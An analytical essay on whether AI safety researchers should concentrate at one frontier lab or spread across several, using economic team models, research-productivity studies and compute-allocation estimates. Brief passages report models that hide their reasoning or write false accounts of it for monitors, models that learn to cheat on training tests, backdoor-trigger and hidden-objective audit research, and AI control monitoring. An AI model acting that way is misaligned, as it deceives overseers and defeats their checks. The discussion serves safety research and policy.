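*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) studies jobs in which one mistake can ruin everything. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, but it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, each worker has a skill, q, the average share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. Multiplying everyone's q together gives the share that survives the whole job. Two mediocre workers can't replace one good worker,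 just as a second mediocre cook can't rescue a bad meal.

The Swiss-cheese model describes the opposite case. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares an organisation's defences to slices of cheese. Some slices are machines, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people or procedures. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move around. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because another slice stops the accident, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up.

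An example with four safety researchers shows how differently these two kinds of work behave. Two of them do their part correctly 90% of the time, and the other two 50% of the time. Two labs each need two researchers. In an O-ring process, a lab succeeds only if both of its researchers do their part correctly, while in a Swiss-cheese process it succeeds if at least one does. The totals are the expected number of labs, out of two, that succeed.

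| Process | Strong with strong, weak with weak | One strong and one weak at each lab |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring | 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |
| Swiss cheese | 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 | 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 |

Under the O-ring model, replacing a weak researcher with a strong one adds 0.36 if their colleague is strong but only 0.20 if their colleague is weak, so the best people add the most alongside other good people. Under the Swiss cheese model, the same replacement adds 0.20 beside a weak colleague but only 0.04 beside a strong one, who would probably have caught the problem anyway. Kremer also mentions this second case, using the example of a pilot and a backup pilot, where it is best to pair the most skilled with the least skilled.

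Both results are for teams of two, so they may not hold for bigger teams. An O-ring process is a reason to gather the most talented researchers together, but two labs could still have the same number of staff. Kremer also points out that skilled people may gather for other reasons, such as being better at teaching and learning from each other. That would favour concentrating talent even in work where no single mistake would ruin the whole project.

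Safety work at a lab includes both steps that must all succeed and defences that back each other up. To stop the release of a dangerous model, someone has to design a good test, run it properly, interpret the result and persuade management to act. If any of these steps fails, the others are wasted. But the lab may also have a monitor that watches the model after release and security staff who limit what it can reach, so a failed test needn't lead to disaster. An excellent team might be much better at stopping a dangerous release than a team of mixed ability, but a lab with no defences would gain a lot from even a mediocre one.

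The Swiss-cheese calculations assume that people make mistakes independently, which is often false. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this assumption matters. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together if their failures are independent, but a one in ten chance if they always fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses.

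People can share weaknesses too. Suppose the weaker researcher at each of the two labs misses everything the stronger one misses. Two strong researchers together are then no better than one, at 0.90. Pairing strong with strong has a total value of 1.40, against 1.80 for mixing, so mixing's advantage grows from 0.16 to 0.40. If colleagues at a big lab come to think alike, that is a reason to spread out, though a weaker one if the people who leave had the same mentors and take the same assumptions with them. Trammell makes a similar point about AI researchers, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

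One of the shared weaknesses on Dung and Mai's list is that a developer may be unwilling or unable to spend money on safety or accept a less capable model for its sake. At a careless lab, that could make every layer of protection fail at once. Reason likewise traces many accidents to earlier decisions by managers and designers, which leave staff short of time, colleagues or equipment. Sending a researcher to such a lab may therefore add less protection than it seems to, because the same weakness could undermine their work too.

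### What the evidence has to supply

Choosing between concentration and dispersion requires at least rough answers to six questions:

- How does a safety team's output change with its size? Above all, is there a critical mass, and is it closer to 5 people or 50?
- How likely is each lab to build the systems that matter most?
- How much more can a researcher get done at one lab than at another, given its computing power, models and management?
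- How much of the work can other labs use, and how much of it does the employer publish?
- How many people does a lab need before it can apply methods from elsewhere?
- Do colleagues mostly depend on each other's work or back each other up, and do they make the same mistakes?

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how progress changes with group size. Nobody can run that experiment with rival companies' safety departments, so the evidence on human teams has to come from other fields and from the few cases where researchers have changed labs.

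The model leaves out some important things. It adds the labs' results together, but if a disaster at any one lab would harm everybody, the labs' chances of avoiding disaster should be multiplied, which means a badly staffed lab does much more harm. It treats each lab's weight as fixed, although a good safety team might help a company attract customers and engineers, making it more likely to reach the front. It also assumes that safety researchers never do harm, which critics of safety work at the labs would dispute.

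The model also leaves out time. A beginner might learn faster in a team of a hundred, then do more good by moving to a team of five a few years later. Gathering people for training and spreading them out afterwards could beat any permanent split, provided they were willing to leave and the most dangerous systems didn't arrive before they moved.

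## Do safety researchers achieve more in larger teams?

In a large team, someone will probably know that an idea failed two years ago, which can save a colleague months. Beginners have senior people to learn from. The team can divide the labour, so that a person who is good at training models doesn't also have to design tests for deception. Members can also share tools. If software for running safety experiments needs one full-time engineer, that engineer is a fifth of a team of five but only a fiftieth of a team of fifty.

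These advantages could produce a critical mass, like the threshold in the three-lab model. Or they could produce an agglomeration effect, where each person's output rises gradually as colleagues join, without a threshold. Hardly anyone has measured either effect in AI safety, so most of the evidence comes from other sciences.

### How big is a critical mass?

*Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) compares the quality of research groups with their number of staff, using Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise. In that exercise, reviewers graded the research that universities submitted in each subject. Kenna and Berche turned each group's grades into a quality score using the weights in England's funding formula, which counted world-leading work seven times as much, and internationally excellent work three times as much, as internationally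 recognized work.

In most subjects, quality rose with group size up to a breakpoint, then rose more slowly or stopped rising. Kenna and Berche explain this by counting pairs of colleagues. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so five people make 10 pairs and ten people make 45. If each pair that talks regularly improves the work a little, quality per person rises with N. But people can keep up with only so many colleagues, so a group that grows past the breakpoint splits into smaller circles.

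They define critical mass by asking where a new staff member would do the most good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality per head is 1 + 0.1N in a group of N people, up to 20 people, and stays at 3 in larger groups. A group's total output is its quality per head times its size.

- A sixth member raises the group's total output by 2.1.
- An eleventh member raises it by 3.1.
- A twentieth member raises it by 4.9.
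- Every member after the twentieth raises it by 3.

A newcomer therefore does more good in a group of ten than in a group of a hundred, but less good in a group of five. The critical mass here is about ten, half the breakpoint. This threshold is much milder than the one in the three-lab model, because a group below it still gets useful work done.

Estimates of critical mass vary a lot by subject. The estimate was 2 or less for pure mathematics, about 6 for applied mathematics, about 13 for physics and about 20 for the medical sciences. For computer science, the closest subject to AI safety, three different estimates fitted the data about equally well. Kenna and Berche think computer science is several disciplines with different ways of working.

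Where a safety researcher should go depends on which of the three candidates is right. The table applies each one to McAleese's counts for four labs, which range from 5 people at Meta to 40 at Anthropic, and assumes that quality stops rising at the breakpoint.

| Critical mass in computer science | Breakpoint | Where newcomers would add the most |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 11.3 | Meta, if at least two join together |
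| 16.3 | 32.5 | Google DeepMind |
| 24.6 | 49.1 | Anthropic |

The lowest estimate of critical mass is the least certain. Kenna and Berche couldn't rule out that there was no real break at that size, and quality kept rising with group size above it. But even the highest estimate, 25, is only half the threshold of 50 that made the even split fail. With McAleese's figure of 90 lab researchers, three labs could reach a critical mass of 25, or five could reach 16. The critical-mass estimates are therefore a reason to avoid teams of two or three, but they give little support to putting nearly everyone at one lab.

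Quality may cause size rather than the reverse, because good departments attract money and staff. Kenna and Berche reply that quality would then keep rising with size until it reached the maximum score, and it doesn't. This reply is weak because a university may cap the size of an excellent department when it runs out of posts or offices.

The result also depends on how one measures quality. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper defending the same theory, acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts found no critical mass. This may be because reviewers notice good work that is rarely cited, or because they are kinder to large, famous departments. Kenna and Berche also left out engineering because they found no clear pattern there, so their result may not apply to the large share of safety work that is engineering.

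### Do researchers gain from having more colleagues nearby?

The usual source for agglomeration effects in research is a 2021 study of American inventors by the economist Enrico Moretti. Using patents filed between 1971 and 2007, Moretti compared the number of patents an inventor produced in a year with the number of other inventors in the same city and field. Inventors in a cluster 1% larger produced about 0.07% more patents each (an elasticity of 0.0676).

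To apply this to teams, suppose each member of a team of n people produces nᵉ units of research, where e is the elasticity. Merging three equal teams triples the size of each person's team, so each person's output, and therefore the total, rises by a factor of 3ᵉ. With Moretti's elasticity of 0.0676, that is 3^0.0676 ≈ 1.08, a gain of about 8%.

That gain is small, and getting it would leave two labs with no safety researchers. The earlier model of exportable research assumed a much stronger effect, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.2. In that model, one large team with two outposts of ten did 13% better than an equal split. With Moretti's elasticity, the lead shrinks to about 4%.

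Moretti also estimated that the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents a year if every city had the same number of inventors in each field. This loss is larger than the gain from merging three teams because real clusters differ enormously in size, and an even spread would break up the largest ones.

Even these modest figures may be too high. Wiebe (2026) rechecked Moretti's data and code for *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, a comment accepted by the journal that published Moretti's study. On a sample that others can reproduce, the elasticity is 0.0588, which would make the gain from merging three teams about 7%.

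Inventors in large clusters may be more productive because of the cluster, or because productive inventors move there. Moretti tried to separate these explanations by following inventors who changed cities, but Wiebe found that the calculation didn't use the change in cluster size that came with the move. A corrected version shows no effect, though errors in the data about who moved could be hiding a real one.

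Moretti's other test used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to isolate growth that didn't come from local conditions, such as a subsidy. The code didn't sort the data by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's. After Wiebe corrected this, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

Patent quality is also a problem, since Wiebe found that patents from larger clusters received fewer citations each, perhaps because big companies file weak patents to use in lawsuits. *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe's own account of the work, reports that correcting another coding error roughly triples the estimated loss from spreading inventors evenly, but adjusting for patent quality brings it back to about Moretti's original 11%. That estimate may be reasonable if clusters really cause the extra patents, which is now in doubt.

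More important for the choice between labs, Moretti's clusters are cities. An inventor in Silicon Valley belongs to the same cluster whether she works for a giant company or a start-up. Anthropic and OpenAI are in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind has a safety team in the Bay Area. If a safety researcher leaves Anthropic for one of the others without leaving the area, the cluster stays the same size, so Moretti's elasticity predicts no loss of productivity.

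The prediction is probably slightly too optimistic. Researchers at rival labs can meet for dinner and discuss published papers, but they usually can't show each other unreleased models or unfinished results. Some of the benefit of having colleagues nearby must therefore be limited to people at the same company, though Moretti's figures don't measure how much.

### What happens when colleagues disappear?

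*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) uses the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany to get around the problem that good scientists tend to gather in the same places. In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. Within two years, universities lost about 14% of their physicists, 13% of their chemists and 18% of their mathematicians, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Losses ranged from none in some departments to many in others.

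Waldinger followed the scientists who stayed, using records of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no sign that those in the worst-hit departments published less or produced less influential work than those in untouched ones, even where the departed colleagues were outstanding. Their output should have fallen if nearby colleagues make a scientist more productive.

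By contrast, in Waldinger's 2009 working paper, a scientist who lost a co-author of average quality became about 13% less productive in physics and 16.5% less productive in chemistry. Productivity fell only if the two had written together within the previous four years. Many of these co-authors worked at different universities and collaborated by letter.

A safety team is more like a group of co-authors than a German physics department, where professors could work on unrelated problems. Splitting up people in the middle of a project could therefore harm their work. But while the German posts mostly stayed empty, a researcher who changes labs can find new collaborators, and so can the colleagues left behind. The harm lasts if the new lab has nobody suitable to work with, or if confidentiality rules end a partnership that two universities would have allowed to continue.

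Beginners seem to need good colleagues nearby much more than established researchers do. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that local faculty quality mattered greatly for PhD students, who didn't yet have a professional network elsewhere, but not for professors. This supports training people in a strong team and letting them move on later. It also suggests that an experienced researcher may lose less by joining a small team than a newcomer would.

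### Are small teams more original?

Large teams could produce more research but fewer new ideas. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version published in *Nature* in 2019 covered 65 million and counted teams of three or fewer as small, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

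They used a measure called the disruption index. Take a paper and look at what later researchers cite. Let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A score near 1 means the paper has replaced the work it built on. A score near −1 means people cite it together with that older work, so it has developed an existing idea. Both kinds of paper can be valuable.

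As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 50% for software and 30% for patents. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5%. Teams of ten were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper. Nearly two thirds of the pattern remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to the kind of person who likes working alone.

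Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the index is biased against large teams. Large teams cite more references, so a later paper is more likely to happen to cite one of them. Suppose a paper with a short reference list has F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2, so D is 0.4. With a longer list, the same paper might have F = 4, B = 4 and R = 12, and D would fall to zero even though the discovery is the same.

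Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from the papers of larger teams until their reference lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also built a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and takes the average. Across 47 million papers, this index rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It was much better than the old one at identifying papers that had won Nobel Prizes and other honours.

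Lingfei Wu, one of the original researchers, soon replied with two colleagues in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They argue that the new index makes almost every important paper look disruptive. An obscure reference can't have many citations in common with a famous paper, so the famous paper scores close to 1 against it, and a long list of such references raises its average. Their example is a Nobel-winning experiment that created an exotic state of matter in sodium shortly after another group did so in rubidium. It plainly extended the earlier result, but it scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one.

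Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references in a set of 9.4 million journal articles. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were still more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developmental work. This is a more natural comparison than deleting references, but it covers only the most developmental 5% of papers. Large teams could produce more of those papers and still be more disruptive on average. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive. The dispute is too unsettled to guide a researcher's choice of employer.

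Computing was also an exception to the original pattern. Wu and colleagues' database covered journals, but computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. AI safety researchers publish at conferences and on websites, so the database would have missed most of their work.

These studies treat a list of authors as a team, whereas a lab's safety team is a department. If small groups do have more original ideas, a lab can divide a department of a hundred into twenty groups of five without anyone changing employer. Spreading researchers across more labs would help originality only if people in a big department come to think alike even when they work separately.

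### Evidence from AI safety itself

Some safety experiments need a lot of people. In 2025, Anthropic published an alignment audit in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four other teams to find it. Three of the teams succeeded. The paper has 35 authors, some from outside the company. A team of three couldn't have run this experiment properly, because the auditors mustn't know the objective in advance.

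Small groups have also started new lines of research. In a 2023 paper, Buck Shlegeris and three co-authors introduced AI control, which uses monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a model from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. They tested it on models that any customer could pay to use, and safety teams at several labs have since taken up the approach.

Shlegeris also co-wrote a 2024 Anthropic paper with 38 other people, on models trained to misbehave when given a particular trigger. A long list of authors therefore doesn't show that one organisation needs to employ them all. Researchers from different organisations can work together on a large project and then return to their own work, if their employers agree.

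A handful of well-known papers can't show which team size works better, because people remember the small group that founded a field and forget the many that produced nothing. For a fair test, someone would need to count the useful results each lab's safety team produced over several years and divide by the number of researchers.

The closest evidence is the comparison of the labs' published work that mentioned DeepMind researchers' trouble getting resources. It measures safety's share of each lab's publications, not whether larger teams achieve more. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and an AI model judged from the titles which were about safety. Safety's share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

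Safety's share of Anthropic's publications may have fallen simply because the company published more about its products, even if its safety researchers achieved no less. One reader pointed out that the count also missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another noted that labs keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret, and that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research. The author did not measure output per researcher, so the count can't show whether large teams are more productive.

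### How far the other sciences are a guide

AI may be changing the effect of team size faster than anyone can measure it. Kenna and Berche's explanation depends on how many people a person can talk to. If AI agents can criticise a draft, write the experimental software and run the tests, a team of five may get benefits that once required twenty people, which should lower the critical mass for research. Agents may help less with mentoring, because beginners still have to learn which results to distrust, including the agents' own.

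The studies are a much poorer guide to in-house work. Reviewers graded research, Moretti counted patents, and Waldinger looked at publications and citations. None measured whether researchers could stop an employer from releasing something dangerous. A team might be large enough to write excellent papers but have nobody senior enough to be invited to the meeting where managers decide on the release.

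## Do safety researchers get the computing power and models they need?

Many safety experiments require computer chips, and some also require a model that the researcher's employer hasn't released. Managers control access to both, so the lab she joins partly determines which experiments she can do.

### Which safety work needs a lot of computing power?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new test can find hidden flaws in a model. She trains 20 versions with different flaws, because the test might catch a single flaw by luck. Each version takes 100 chips for a week, so the experiment needs 2,000 chip-weeks. She could finish in four weeks with 500 chips, but with 50 she would need 40 weeks, and by then her lab would probably have moved on to another model.

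Monitoring is expensive for a different reason. If a second model reads everything a company's AI agents do, the cost grows with their workload and continues for as long as they run. Reading only a sample costs less but could miss a rare, important action.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then using "vast amounts of compute" (computing power) to do that research on a huge scale. To check its methods, OpenAI would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tests caught the worst kinds of misalignment. Under a plan like this, computing power would partly replace researchers, and a lab's safety budget could matter more than the size of its team.

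Researchers also need models capable enough for their experiments. They can't use a model that loses track of a task after ten minutes to test whether a safeguard would stop a week-long attempt at sabotage. Some experiments also require the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Customers can send a released model questions and read its answers, but they usually can't retrain it however they like or examine what happens inside it.

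Plenty of safety work needs neither a big budget nor a secret model. People can work out how a safeguard might fail, design a test, or write the procedure a company follows when a model fails a test. Shlegeris and colleagues needed only public models for their 2023 control experiments, and researchers who study the insides of models can learn a lot from small ones that are free to download. People who do this kind of work have little reason to join a lab for its computing power.

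### What happened to OpenAI's 20%?

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. It created a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to 20%, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

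The shortage is fairly well established. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to the story, but Leike had said publicly, on resigning, that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". How much the team should have had is less clear, because nobody told its members how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year until a large final instalment.

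OpenAI later said it was still keeping the promise, which it took to cover safety work across the company. The announcement partly supports this reading, since OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But it announced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, and most readers understandably thought the chips were mainly for that team.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI companies, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 103,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2023. The H100 is a chip widely used to train AI. The promised fifth would be 20,600, or about 820 for each of the roughly 25 people still on the team when OpenAI broke it up in May 2024. At 5% a year, each would have had about 200, and at 1%, about 40. These figures are rough, because OpenAI may have had fewer chips in July 2023 or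 may have counted some that it had ordered but not yet received.

Even in the generous version, 20,600 H100 equivalents would have been only 1.2% of the roughly 1.74 million OpenAI had by the end of 2025. A safety team at a fast-growing lab should ask for a percentage of the lab's computing power each year, because a fixed number of chips soon becomes a small share of the total.

Several of Kahn's sources blamed the shortage partly on politics. In November 2023, Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Five sources said getting chips became harder afterwards, and without Sutskever the team had nobody influential enough to argue for its share. Another source said the trouble had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true. Either way, a team of about 25 at a leading lab went short despite a public promise, so joining a fairly large team doesn't guarantee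 enough chips.

### How much would ten people get?

Shlegeris assumed that the ten worried employees at the imagined careless company would get 3% of its computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague who had argued for a high figure, reasoned that such a company might have 1,000 researchers, so ten people would be 1% of the headcount and might expect 1% of the chips. Greenblatt thought they could get more because many of their requests would be easy to justify on other grounds. Monitoring how staff use AI could be useful to the company anyway, as could training a model to give forecasts and advice.

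Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but lowered his estimate to about 0.3%. He argued that safety staff don't need as many chips as a team that trains ever larger models. He added that the company would presumably consider their projects less useful than its other research, or someone would already be doing them. Shah thought even ten unusually well-chosen people would get more like 1% than 3%.

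Another commenter objected that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment. That depends on what OpenAI meant by the promise. At the end of 2024, shortly before this exchange, OpenAI had about 386,000 H100 equivalents, and 3% of that is about 11,600. This is more than twice the promised amount if OpenAI meant 5% a year, but only a little over half of it if OpenAI meant a full 20% throughout.

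The table applies the three shares to a company of OpenAI's size. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power, or 900,000 H100 equivalents, went to research and development in 2025, and the rest mostly served customers. The last column uses the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

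| Share for ten people | H100 equivalents per person, from all computing | H100 equivalents per person, from research computing only | Cost per person, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5,200 | 2,700 | $150 million |
| 1% | 1,700 | 900 | $50 million |
| 0.3% | 520 | 270 | $15 million |

Anthropic's July estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research computing provides a rough check on these guesses. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the company spent about $4.1 billion of its $6.8 billion cloud bill on training models, so research took about 60% of its computing. Safety work would then use about 3.6% of all Anthropic's computing. Dividing that share of its 1.19 million H100 equivalents among the 40 technical safety researchers in McAleese's survey gives each about 1,070.

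This calculation mixes figures from different dates. Anthropic has since added many chips, which would raise the number per person, and probably has more than 40 safety researchers, which would lower it. Still, if 3% were right, safety staff at a careless company of OpenAI's size would have about five times as many chips each as those at Anthropic, which is hard to believe. Even at 1%, they would have more. Shah's 0.3% would give them about half as many, which seems the most plausible of the three.

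Shah also thought that ten people could do useful safety work with 0.3%, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. At a lab of OpenAI's size, that share would be about 5,200 H100 equivalents for the whole group. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. The group could repeat that training in about three times as long if they had the engineering skill and used the chips for nothing else. They couldn't train a 2026 frontier model, but they could run many smaller experiments. At xAI, which had about 615,000 H100 equivalents in December 2025, 0.3% would give the group only about 1,800.

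### Does a larger team get more for each member?

Whether safety researchers get the computing power and models they need affects whether they should gather at a few labs or spread across many. Suppose a team of n people with K chips produces √(nK) units of research. If the company gives its safety team a fixed number of chips, doubling the staff raises output by only 41%, because each person has half as many chips. If each recruit comes with her own allowance of chips, so that K doubles along with n, output doubles too.

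A fixed team budget therefore gives the square-root curve of the three-lab model, where an equal split did nearly as well as the best split. If each researcher gets an allowance instead, returns don't diminish, and everyone should go to the lab most likely to matter. How a company budgets computing power could therefore determine whether researchers should gather or spread out, even if they gained nothing from having more colleagues.

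Real budgets probably fall in between. At OpenAI's quarterly reviews, managers could take a team's growth into account, but they could also refuse to. Even with the same number of chips per person, a large team has an advantage over a small one because it can pool more of them. Twenty-five people with 200 chips each can run an experiment that needs 5,000, if 24 of them are willing to wait to run their own.

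AI agents make a researcher's budget more important. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If agents do much of the programming and run many of the experiments, a new researcher without a budget for them may add little.

Nobody has published safety budgets and headcounts for several labs over time, so we can't see how chips per person change as teams grow. But we can work out what share of its computing each lab would have to give its safety researchers to match Anthropic's rough figure of 1,070 H100 equivalents per researcher. The headcounts below come from McAleese, except xAI's, which comes from Olson's count.

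| Lab | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Safety researchers | Share of computing needed to match Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 40 | 3.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 30 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 15 | 0.9% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| xAI | 615,000 | 2 or 3 | 0.3% to 0.5% |

A lab with few safety researchers could match Anthropic's computing power per safety researcher by setting aside a small share of its own. Half a percent of Meta's computing power would be enough for five people. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised its AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", although its safety staff may not get an equal share. The share OpenAI would need depends heavily on how many safety staff are counted. It would be about 12% for the 200 or so in Olson's broader count, but many of those people probably don't run large experiments.

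### Does Anthropic give its safety researchers more than Google DeepMind does?

One of Mark Xu's respondents guessed that Anthropic devotes more computing power to safety than Google DeepMind does. On the figures in the table, this would be true if DeepMind devoted less than about 2% of its computing power to safety. That threshold is uncertain because Epoch AI puts DeepMind's total between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The threshold would be about 3.2% at the low end of that range and 1.3% at the high end.

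DeepMind's actual share isn't public. The guess is plausible given Anthropic's stronger safety culture, but there is no direct evidence for it. Hearsay that DeepMind's safety researchers struggle to get resources fits the guess, but slow approvals could explain that as well as a small budget could.

Owning its chips also gives Google less of an advantage than *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* suggests. About half of Google's AI computing power serves its cloud business, and much of that goes to outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses between a third and two thirds of Google's total.

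Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic had also agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. Xu feared that a supplier would become a competitor, but xAI was already a competitor when it agreed to supply Anthropic. Anthropic still depends on its suppliers, though so far they have been willing to sell to it.

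### Who can study an unreleased model?

An outside group with a generous donor can rent chips, but it can't rent a model that a lab keeps to itself. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer think that the strongest models can be released safely. Some of these models hide their reasoning, or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

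Labs already use models they don't intend to sell. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it was noticeably better than the company's other models at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one earlier that year. By November, people at both companies were discussing whether to reserve all future frontier models for internal use.

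Outsiders' lack of access to unreleased models is a strong argument for having safety researchers at every frontier lab. If a kind of deception appears only in the most capable models, outsiders may not be able to study it until months later, or ever. This includes safety researchers at rival labs, since people at Anthropic can't inspect the internals of OpenAI's unreleased models, however many of them there are.

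Outsiders can instead study open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2026, the best of these was six to seven months behind closed models at hacking and other cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI. It was presumably further behind the models that labs had not released.

Labs also train their models in similar ways. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to cheat on the tests instead of doing the task. If researchers at one lab publish findings about a new way this training can go wrong, the other labs know what to look for, but someone still has to check each lab's own model.

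The outside auditors promised in the White House accord could do some of the checking, but an auditor who arrives shortly before a release may miss months of internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. If so, someone needs to monitor models long before anyone plans a release, which is easier for an employee than for an outside auditor.

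The argument supports having at least a few people at each lab, but it doesn't require equal teams. It also depends on those people being allowed to use the strongest models and to tell others what they find. A company that cares little about the risk might forbid them to publish evidence that its model is dangerous. They could then use that evidence only to influence their own employer.

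## What can a small safety team change inside a lab?

A small safety team usually can't order anyone to do anything. It has to persuade managers or do useful work that no one will block. Spreading safety researchers across every frontier lab would create several such teams, so the case for doing it depends partly on how much influence they would have.

### Ten worried employees

The ten employees in Buck Shlegeris's scenario work for a company that occasionally talks about the dangers of AI but doesn't take misalignment seriously. The company is in a hurry, bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Shlegeris thinks at least some of the leading companies will probably be this careless if powerful AI arrives soon. He contrasts such a company with a lab careful enough to want less than a 1% chance of its AI systems escaping in their first year of use.

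The ten could try the same things as staff at a responsible company. They could gather concrete evidence that the models are dangerous, which might win over some managers, or introduce safety measures that make a disaster less likely. They could also do alignment research, hoping to produce a model they would trust to make some decisions for them. Shlegeris is mostly interested in the safety measures.

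He assumes that the company is like many start-ups, where employees who want something done can often do it themselves. This gives the ten some freedom but no authority. Suppose they introduce a check that makes another team wait a day before each experiment. The other team complains, and a manager who never cared about the check removes it. If the ten do all the extra work themselves, nobody has much reason to complain, and leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them. Their measures can therefore be complicated, as long as nobody else has to deal with the complications. The measures also have to use little computing power, because the ten would have at most a few per cent of the company's total.

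The ten's priorities depend on the competition. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, Shlegeris thinks the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave research that other companies could use to people elsewhere. If the careless company is clearly ahead, the more responsible companies should perhaps prioritize research it could use over reducing the risks from their own models. Either way, the ten would rely on larger teams elsewhere for much of their research.

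### Why Shlegeris makes an exception for Anthropic

Shlegeris thinks ten people working on safety at a lab are "much better than zero" and would like every major developer to have at least a few. If someone is thinking of leaving a company with very few safety staff, he usually advises them to stay, though this depends on their skills.

He doesn't apply this argument to Anthropic, where he expects one more person to add far less because many people there will try to introduce reasonable safety measures anyway. He still thinks Anthropic might be a good place to do exportable research. The case for this exception is weaker if more and more measures become worth introducing, as might happen at a lab whose models are improving quickly, or if some jobs need far more than one person.

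### Objections from people who know the labs

Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind safety researcher who doubted that the ten would get much computing power, had a bigger objection. He thought they could do "approximately zero useful things" without making anybody else's work harder. Outsiders tend to underestimate how complicated a large AI company's software is and how many constraints the company works under. Even asking another team how its system works takes some of that team's time.

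Another commenter agreed that people at a busy company get something barely working and then move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it.

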